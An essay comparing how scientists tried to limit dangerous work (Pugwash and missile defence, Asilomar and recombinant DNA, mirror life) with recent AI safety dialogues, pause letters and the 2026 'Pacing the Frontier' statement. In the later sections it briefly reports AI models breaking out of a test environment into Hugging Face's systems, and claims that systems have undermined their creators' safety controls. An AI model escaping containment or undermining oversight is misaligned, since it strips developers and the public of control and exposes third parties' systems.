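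### How Pugwash began and ran

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto that warned of nuclear war and called on scientists to meet. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. According to Rani, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance at the time to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The meeting grew into a regular series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still runs today. The conferences also led to smaller gatherings, including the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, where people who had met at the conferences could talk for longer.

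The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. It chose the delegates and watched them, and one attendee was a KGB agent. To be of much use to the Western scientists, a delegate had to depart from the official line at times, but he could lose his place if he did so too openly. The surveillance may still have helped the scientists' ideas reach Soviet leaders, since it gave those leaders a reason to read about the meetings.

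Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, thought the conferences mattered because people who knew the problems well could unofficially inform the government bodies dealing with them (quoted in lecture slides by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista). Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, adds that Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership because leaders respected them, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. A foreigner who persuaded a few Soviet academicians could therefore hope to influence policy much more than one who persuaded a few American professors.

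### The argument against missile defence

Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s some American scientists had concluded that these weapons were dangerous, for two reasons. The cheapest way to counter a rival's defences is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them, so defences speed up the arms race. Defences also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because interceptors work better against an enemy who has already lost much of his arsenal.

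Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on nuclear arms control, a case study in the journal issue that Haas introduced, traces such ideas to an American epistemic community of strategists and scientists. Evangelista's slides list McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, both later national security advisers, among those who attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960. So the ideas could reach the American government without Pugwash, which mattered mainly as a route into the Soviet government.

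Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case to a Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Von Hippel (1989) recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists also told Soviet colleagues that year, including the physicist Lev Artsimovich, that the systems would fail against a determined adversary. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit the systems.

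The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January but sympathetic later in the year, after more informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after the change thought those meetings had caused it. Rani, whose account relies mostly on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, regards this as strong evidence that the talks changed what participants wanted. The episode also suggests that the formal conferences were not enough by themselves, and that the scientists needed the repeated contact the conferences had made possible.

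Some Soviet citizens who had not attended Pugwash came to oppose missile defence by reading American arguments. But these arguments usually started from American interests, and Soviet readers had little reason to trust them. At a private meeting, an American could argue from the Soviet point of view and answer objections. For these reasons, Rani thinks most of the Soviet scientists would probably not have changed their minds without the talks.

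### From the scientists to the Kremlin

It is harder to show that the scientists then changed Soviet policy. A small group that included the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the premier Alexei Kosygin and a commission on arms control decided that policy. Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to several of these people. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement drew political leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group.

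Very little evidence survives of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders. Rani does not give this much weight, because Soviet policy-making was so secret. But Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at first reacted angrily to the argument. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara later recalled that when he made it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. This was three years after the conversations that von Hippel describes, so the scientists had either not yet reached Kosygin or not convinced him. The summit also shows that Soviet leaders could hear the argument directly from American officials.

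The Soviet government later gave the American strategic argument as its own reason for limits, in public and in private. Evangelista takes this as a sign that scientists had taught the argument to Soviet leaders. Repeating it could also have been a convenient way to tell the US government that the Soviets were ready to negotiate.

The participants remembered the talks as important. After President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the committee recalled that American physicists had played key roles in persuading senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. The letter supports the claim about the scientists, but not the one about Brezhnev.

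The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, which allowed each side two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974. Historians who stress state interests have several explanations for the treaty. Evangelista himself lists rough parity between the arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the Soviet memory of the Second World War. Rani reports that Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control success, and Evangelista and another scholar, Kaufman, agree on this. If technical advisers had already told the two leaders that missile defence would not work, the leaders had little to lose by giving it up and did not need a theory about stability to do so.

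Rani considers it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already given up on the technology and that they still had hopes for it. The scientists' argument would have been crucial only if they still had hopes. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but Rani's conclusion that track-two diplomacy "can have very large effects" is more confident than the evidence allows. One reader objected to that conclusion because Rani's own summary rates the evidence for influence on governments as weak. Another, who was writing a doctorate on arms control agreements, pointed out that the treaty still needed formal negotiations and a private channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Rani replied that the scientists' talks had probably been necessary for Soviet enthusiasm about extensive limits, but not for the treaty itself.

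The same doctoral researcher mentioned recent work by Green, Long, Lieber and Press, who argue that many American policymakers never accepted mutual vulnerability and kept seeking an advantage. If so, the two governments may have signed the treaty without sharing the scientists' reasons for it. Rani also thinks the treaty did little to slow the arms race directly, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing and neither country had near-term plans for a large system. It probably helped mainly by making later negotiations easier.

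### Which treaties can Pugwash claim?

Admirers usually credit Pugwash with much more. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Legion Magazine's *Thinkers, scientists and negotiators* gives almost the same list but credits Pugwash only with background work. A September 1972 draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, held in Millionshchikov's papers, adds the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. The report is a valuable Soviet source from the period, but in it Pugwash participants were describing their own movement to the body that supervised them, so its claim of influence is not independent evidence.

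The evidence is strongest for missile defence, where historians can identify the argument, the people who conveyed it and at least one person who changed his mind. The evidence for the test ban is more mixed. Evangelista's book follows Nikita Khrushchev's changing position in great detail, but access to Khrushchev did not guarantee influence over him. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged him not to resume testing, Khrushchev answered that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. For the other treaties, Gardels and Legion Magazine show at most that Pugwash discussed a subject before governments signed a treaty on it.

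A better-supported success came outside Pugwash in 1986, when the Soviet Academy and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged for American seismologists to monitor the Soviet halt in nuclear testing from inside Kazakhstan. Governments had long disagreed about allowing foreign monitors into the Soviet Union. The scientists set up the instruments themselves, so they did not have to persuade a leader that monitoring was possible. They still needed official permission, and Mikhail Gorbachev was a more willing leader than Khrushchev or Brezhnev.

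Opinions vary on how much influence Pugwash as a whole has had. *Unarmed Forces* argues that the transnational movements were influential, but its publisher acknowledges that many observers consider their influence negligible. *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, a book chapter respectful of the organisation, calls its impact on world politics modest.

### The academies' quieter channel

The US National Academy of Sciences ran a more discreet dialogue. Its Committee on International Security and Arms Control met a group from the Soviet Academy eight times between June 1981 and April 1986, usually for two or three days. They discussed subjects such as weapons in space and the boundaries of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two sides agreed to issue no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, but the Americans kept their government fully informed.

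In 1986 the committee invited eleven European scientists to Washington in the hope of finding a European partner. One of them was Gottstein, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, who describes the difficult search in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (2011). Germany's Max Planck Society answered that it had no mandate to advise its government, and the British and French academies were similarly evasive. The Italian academy, the Accademia dei Lincei, was the first to set up a working group, on the initiative of the physicist Edoardo Amaldi. It held the first of what became the Amaldi Conferences in Rome in June 1988. Eighteen had taken place by 2010, when Gottstein asked whether they still served their purpose.

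### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings with local partners. The table's details of the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its details of the London meeting come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), except the date, which comes from a Chinese-language notice, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

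| Meeting | What the participants asked for | Officials they met, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | None reported |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI development must not cross | Senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body, safety guarantees from developers, and research funds | A group of policymakers |
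| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations and red lines that outsiders can verify | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None reported |

The Beijing statement called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. The proposed ban also covered systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories said that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

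The Venice meeting produced the most detailed plan. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Developers of models above these thresholds would have to submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that the design has a low probability of causing harm. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. An international body would make sure that states adopted minimum measures such as model registration. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research and development, partly so that states could check each other's claims about training runs.

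The participants in Shanghai said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls. The London declaration is mostly about misuse. It predicts that within a year, people outside governments with minimal technical skill will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now. Focusing on misuse was probably shrewd, since the US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear such attackers despite their rivalry.

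The organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but this is weak evidence because organisers have an interest in reporting a good reception. The leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere, is stronger evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi among the association's leaders, and all three have signed IDAIS statements. But the dialogues may not have caused this overlap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before IDAIS existed. It also gives weight to other international contacts, including the government summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

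IDAIS describes meetings with Chinese officials after two of its first four sessions but does not identify any with serving American officials. Employees of Singapore's media regulator and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development signed IDAIS statements in a personal capacity, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

### Access, secrecy and money

Pugwash was valuable partly because Soviet and American scientists had few other places to meet. Evangelista notes that Chinese and American scientists have had far more contact, so a meeting between them is less special. He leaves open whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice against the wishes of the security establishment. He also notes that China lacks nuclear parity with the United States, while its economy is growing relative to the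 American one. Soviet leaders of the 1970s had more reason to accept limits because their arsenal was equal and their economy was in relative decline. The comparison is about nuclear weapons, but a country trying to catch up in AI could also suspect that a limit would keep it behind.

IDAIS is also less secret than the academies' talks. Its discussions are private, but every meeting so far has ended with a signed public statement. The statements show outsiders what Chinese and Western scientists can agree on, and they give supporters something to quote. They also make the dialogue a form of issue advocacy. The Soviet delegate who changed his mind in 1964 did not have to sign anything, and people drafting a statement for their governments to read may be more guarded than people who have agreed to publish nothing.

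The greatest difference is commercial, since physicists who argued against missile defence did not usually own companies that built it. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed the Shanghai one. Their presence could make the talks more useful, because a company can adopt a safety measure without waiting for a treaty. But they work for competitors and cannot freely discuss how their models work, and a proposed limit may hurt one firm more than another. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, describes the dialogues as the work of "disinterested scientists", which is hard to accept given who signed the statements.

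### The governments' own dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. A track-two dialogue should help with this kind of mismatch. Later that year, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

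In May 2026 Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two sides held the first round in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 26, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments would hold another round in November and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

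On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. A Taiwanese report,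 UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave November 27 as the date of the next round.

Officials still have to settle what the incident channel is for. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

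Some of what the governments are discussing resembles what the scientists requested in Venice, where they asked for incident reporting and for testing before release. But Dür's warning about lucky groups applies, because other events could have produced the same result. Shortly before Bessent said in May that the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear that hackers would exploit it. In July some 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave both governments a new reason to want a hotline.

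IDAIS does not appear in Xinhua's announcement, the Chinese commerce ministry's account of the first round or press reports of Bessent's speech. Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who led the first round, are not scientists. If the scientists' meetings contributed, it was most likely through the Chinese participants who also hold positions at home. One way to check would be to see whether any of them, or their American counterparts, advise the officials who run the new channel. But as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not identify who would staff it.

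## When do researchers agree to limit their own work?

The Pugwash scientists had to persuade a government before their ideas could change anything. Researchers who think an experiment is dangerous can act sooner, by not doing it and asking their colleagues to hold off too. But a single laboratory that refuses can create the danger anyway, and may win the credit for the discovery. Szilard met this problem before the war, when he tried to keep fission research secret. According to Time's *Doomsday*, a group of biologists in 1974 were the first scientists to try such self-policing since 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

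### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. They put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Most laboratories used E. coli, a species that also lives in the human gut.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a detailed history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) who had to manage the controversy that followed.

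In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two pieces of bacterial DNA that gave resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers from Cambridge in England asked for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the remaining attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. The Academy chose Paul Berg to lead it.

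The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974, with eleven signatures. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked for caution, but not a halt, in work with other animal DNA. They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

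The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to give up some worthwhile experiments. Boyer and Cohen signed, although they had as much to lose as anyone. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama who had not signed, promised to stop the type 1 experiments he was already doing and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits in some areas. Ephraim Anderson, who studied intestinal infections in London, was angrier. *Nature* had dropped a word when it reprinted the letter, and the misprint seemed to ban his long-standing research.

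### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them leading molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the final list of about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

The meeting nearly broke down over details. A working group on bacterial DNA proposed elaborate restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that they would become law. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

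Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. One group worked late that night and had drafted a design for a safer virus by morning. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen to researchers whose experiments injured someone. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their work. Fredrickson thinks this persuaded the scientists to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

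The organisers wrote a statement overnight. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Just before lunch, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and four or five people opposed it, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is based on the rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and it sets four levels of containment.

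| Level of risk | Main laboratory precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets, lowered air pressure, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria |
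| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with genes that could make bacteria more dangerous |
| Too dangerous for now | None considered adequate | DNA from highly dangerous organisms, toxin genes, and large cultures making harmful products |

Physical and biological barriers could partly replace each other, so a laboratory that used well-tested weakened bacteria might need fewer air locks. The scientists called these classifications provisional. They wanted strict standards at first, to be revised as researchers learned more, and they listed experiments that would help, such as testing how long laboratory bacteria survive in nature.

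At its first meeting, on February 28, the NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The agency published full guidelines on June 23, 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. The NIH loosened the rules on E. coli in January 1979, after experiments had caused no harm.

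This is stronger evidence of influence than Pugwash's record offers. The scientists asked for a committee, and it adopted their rules on its first day. The NIH had had a biohazards committee since 1972, but it had authority only over the agency's own laboratories. The agency might eventually have written some national rules, though it had little apparent reason to do so that early. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the resulting safety protocols are still in force in the United States and have greatly influenced rules elsewhere.

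### Why researchers complied

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed the moratorium, though they had organised the meeting and nobody inspected laboratories to check. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* makes the same claim. It is believable because scientists get credit by publishing, so someone who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had to hide the result or confess.

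There were also few people to persuade. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this work in 1975, which made the work possible to control. He finds it hard to imagine a similar meeting succeeding now because cheap tools have spread so widely.

The NIH paid for most American research on recombinant DNA. Its guidelines were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant. The few private laboratories were outside this system, but the National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies made them comply. The prospect of legislation also encouraged researchers to accept the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, though none passed. Researchers who disliked the guidelines could at least expect scientists to revise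 them, but revision of a statute was less certain.

Complying with the moratorium delayed a laboratory's research but did not end it. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, so most molecular biologists could continue other work. Safer methods were also within reach. The participants believed that weakened bacteria could reduce the hazard by many orders of magnitude, and they agreed to share new strains freely.

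Berg and Singer report that scientists did millions of experiments over the next twenty years without a documented hazard to public health. They accept that the colleagues who had seen no risk were right. Some scientists conclude that the moratorium was a needless disruption. Fredrickson argues that later safety should not count against the decision, which seems fair, because nobody had the data in 1974 and researchers needed to do the experiments to get it.

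### Who was not in the room

On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included the bacterial geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The invited lawyers said much the same about public involvement. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later noted that no ecologists had attended.

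Critics also complain that the organisers left ethics, law and genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because time was short and those uses were still speculative. Their answer is reasonable for gene therapy. Cobb says the organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, according to *Spineless again* in the campaign newsletter Biosafety Now. The answer is less convincing for those, because states had already signed a treaty against them in 1972 and Soviet scientists were at the meeting.

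Money was another omission. Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer technique. AI Futures Project

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI, deals with companies whose commercial interests are public knowledge. At Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, most participants did not know about the patent. According to *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025), one organiser, a Stanford researcher who had no part in the invention, learned of it and kept quiet because the news would have made the meeting look like a way to lift the moratorium and make money. The description fits Berg, the only Stanford scientist on the organising committee. The organiser's silence kept from the others a fact they needed to judge the proposal. Still, profit does not explain the result very well, since Cohen, one of the inventors,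 voted against the statement.

The argument over recombinant DNA then moved to city governments. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council held contentious hearings on research at Harvard and MIT. The hearings began in June 1976, though the National Library of Medicine dates them to 1977. The council held up the riskier experiments for some months while a board of residents from outside the field heard evidence. The board then let the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Its decision is evidence against the fear that laypeople would ban research they did not understand.

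The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it. The NIH answered some of the criticism by opening its committee's meetings and publishing the records. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the committee add lay members. Fredrickson had reservations about this, but later decided that the lay members had eased the political tension.

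J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in a *Science* essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but later led the public to distrust them. When biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, 49 organisations signed a statement challenging the new meeting's democratic legitimacy (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). The statement shows distrust, but it doesn't show that the 1975 meeting caused it. The 1975 meeting had credibility among biologists but much less legitimacy outside their field, in the terms used by Cash and colleagues.

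### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, but chemists can already make some large mirror molecules, and other researchers are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Combining the two methods might one day produce a mirror bacterium.

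In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the paper's 38 authors had long aimed to create them, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, spread through soil and water, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The researchers call their analysis uncertain, but they could not rule out harm to a substantial fraction of species.

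The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria rejected the solution that had worked at Asilomar, which was to use weakened bacteria. They argued that a weakened mirror bacterium would still be dangerous, because once it existed someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguards. They asked governments not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders to say publicly that they would not support it. They also wanted to block two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a complete set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. They did not propose restricting research on individual mirror molecules, since it might lead to longer-lasting drugs.

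The request was easier to accept than a halt to existing experiments. In Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, some of the authors estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. The paper also identified few benefits of mirror bacteria that researchers could not get by other means. However, the restriction has no planned end date, whereas the biologists of 1974 only had to wait until a meeting.

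James Smith, who co-wrote the warning, directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which follows up on it. Creating mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to a rough estimate in an interview with Smith by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. If that is right, a few large funders could stop most attempts by refusing to pay, much as the NIH could in 1975. The cost will probably fall as the methods improve.

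Institutions have mostly responded by holding discussions. The 2025 anniversary meeting brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Biosafety Now reports broad agreement there on red lines around mirror life. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, October 2025) comments on a biosafety and biosecurity workshop that followed. These meetings may help bring about funding rules, but agreement among participants does not bind laboratories that did not attend. The absence of a mirror bacterium does not show that the warning worked either, because nobody could have made one yet.

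### Principles, a pause and a research agenda for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute took AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they adopted the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that each had the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that systems able to rapidly improve themselves should be under strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed, and neither had to change an experiment. Unlike the Berg letter, which named the work that scientists should defer, the principles left each laboratory to decide what counted as cutting corners.

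The institute's open letter of March 2023 was much closer to the Berg letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Bengio, Russell and thousands of others signed, but no leading developer announced a pause in response.

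The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed a six-month pause, about as long as biologists had waited in 1974 and 1975, so the length does not explain why the biologists paused and the AI companies did not. Few of the letter's signers ran the training they wanted to stop, whereas Berg, Boyer and Cohen were limiting their own research. The companies had investors and customers, and no single funder could threaten to cut off all of them. The pause also affected companies unequally. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so companies behind OpenAI could have caught up without breaking it. The signers asked developers to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, but developers had nothing comparable to Brenner's weakened bacteria that might have made the work safe within months.

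The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 asked for much less. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Chinese and American researchers and employees of competing companies, met in Singapore that April to agree on priorities for safety research. The Consensus groups these priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It argues that rivals can gain from sharing some of this work, such as better ways to measure a danger that threatens all of them. Researchers could agree to this without stopping a project or letting anyone inspect their laboratories. A change in what companies and grant-makers fund would be better evidence of the document's influence than the range of participants.

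### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 later. Unlike most of the 2023 signers, these signers worked for the companies that would have to slow down. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

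The frontier lab employees who signed the letter worried that AI systems might soon do most of the work of designing their successors, faster than people could understand or control the results. In the letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later.

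The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reports that the breach alarmed people inside and outside the companies. The breach may have led some people to sign, although Anthropic had already called for similar tools in June.

Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages supporting the letter. Their support did not commit either company to a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. He also said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. That pause was a setback for the company, but it followed a security failure and did not depend on what competitors did.

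Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from game theory. Suppose that two companies each value racing alone at 3, slowing together at 2, racing together at 1 and slowing alone at 0. If the other company slows down, racing is worth 3 instead of 2. If the other races, racing is worth 1 instead of 0. Each company therefore races, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. An expected penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, which is roughly what the threat of losing an NIH grant did for biologists.

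A company that expected to lose control of its own systems might prefer slowing down together with its competitors to racing alone. To slow down, it would then need only assurance that its competitors had done so. A company can give that assurance only if outsiders can check its work. Nolan reports that the companies therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at once.

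An agreement to pace AI development would first have to define what companies must slow down. The AI Futures Project interprets pacing as controlling when developers create systems above a specified level of capability. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would use tests of dangerous capabilities to trigger a pause. A developer whose model failed would pause certain work and notify the other developers, which would pause as well. Both plans need a test that developers cannot easily evade. A biologist could tell from a short description whether an experiment was type 1, but automated AI research has no clear starting point. Anthropic, for example, said in June that Claude already wrote most of the code the company merged.

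### What each agreement cost

| Case | Who had to comply | Who could enforce it | Cost of stopping | How others could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | The NIH and other funders | Seven months' delay for two types of experiment | Published results and colleagues' knowledge | Researchers stopped, then resumed under rules |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Few groups now, perhaps many later | Funders, and governments through new laws | Low now, for a goal at least a decade away | Grant applications and purchases of mirror DNA components | Some researchers turned against their former goal; discussion of rules continues |
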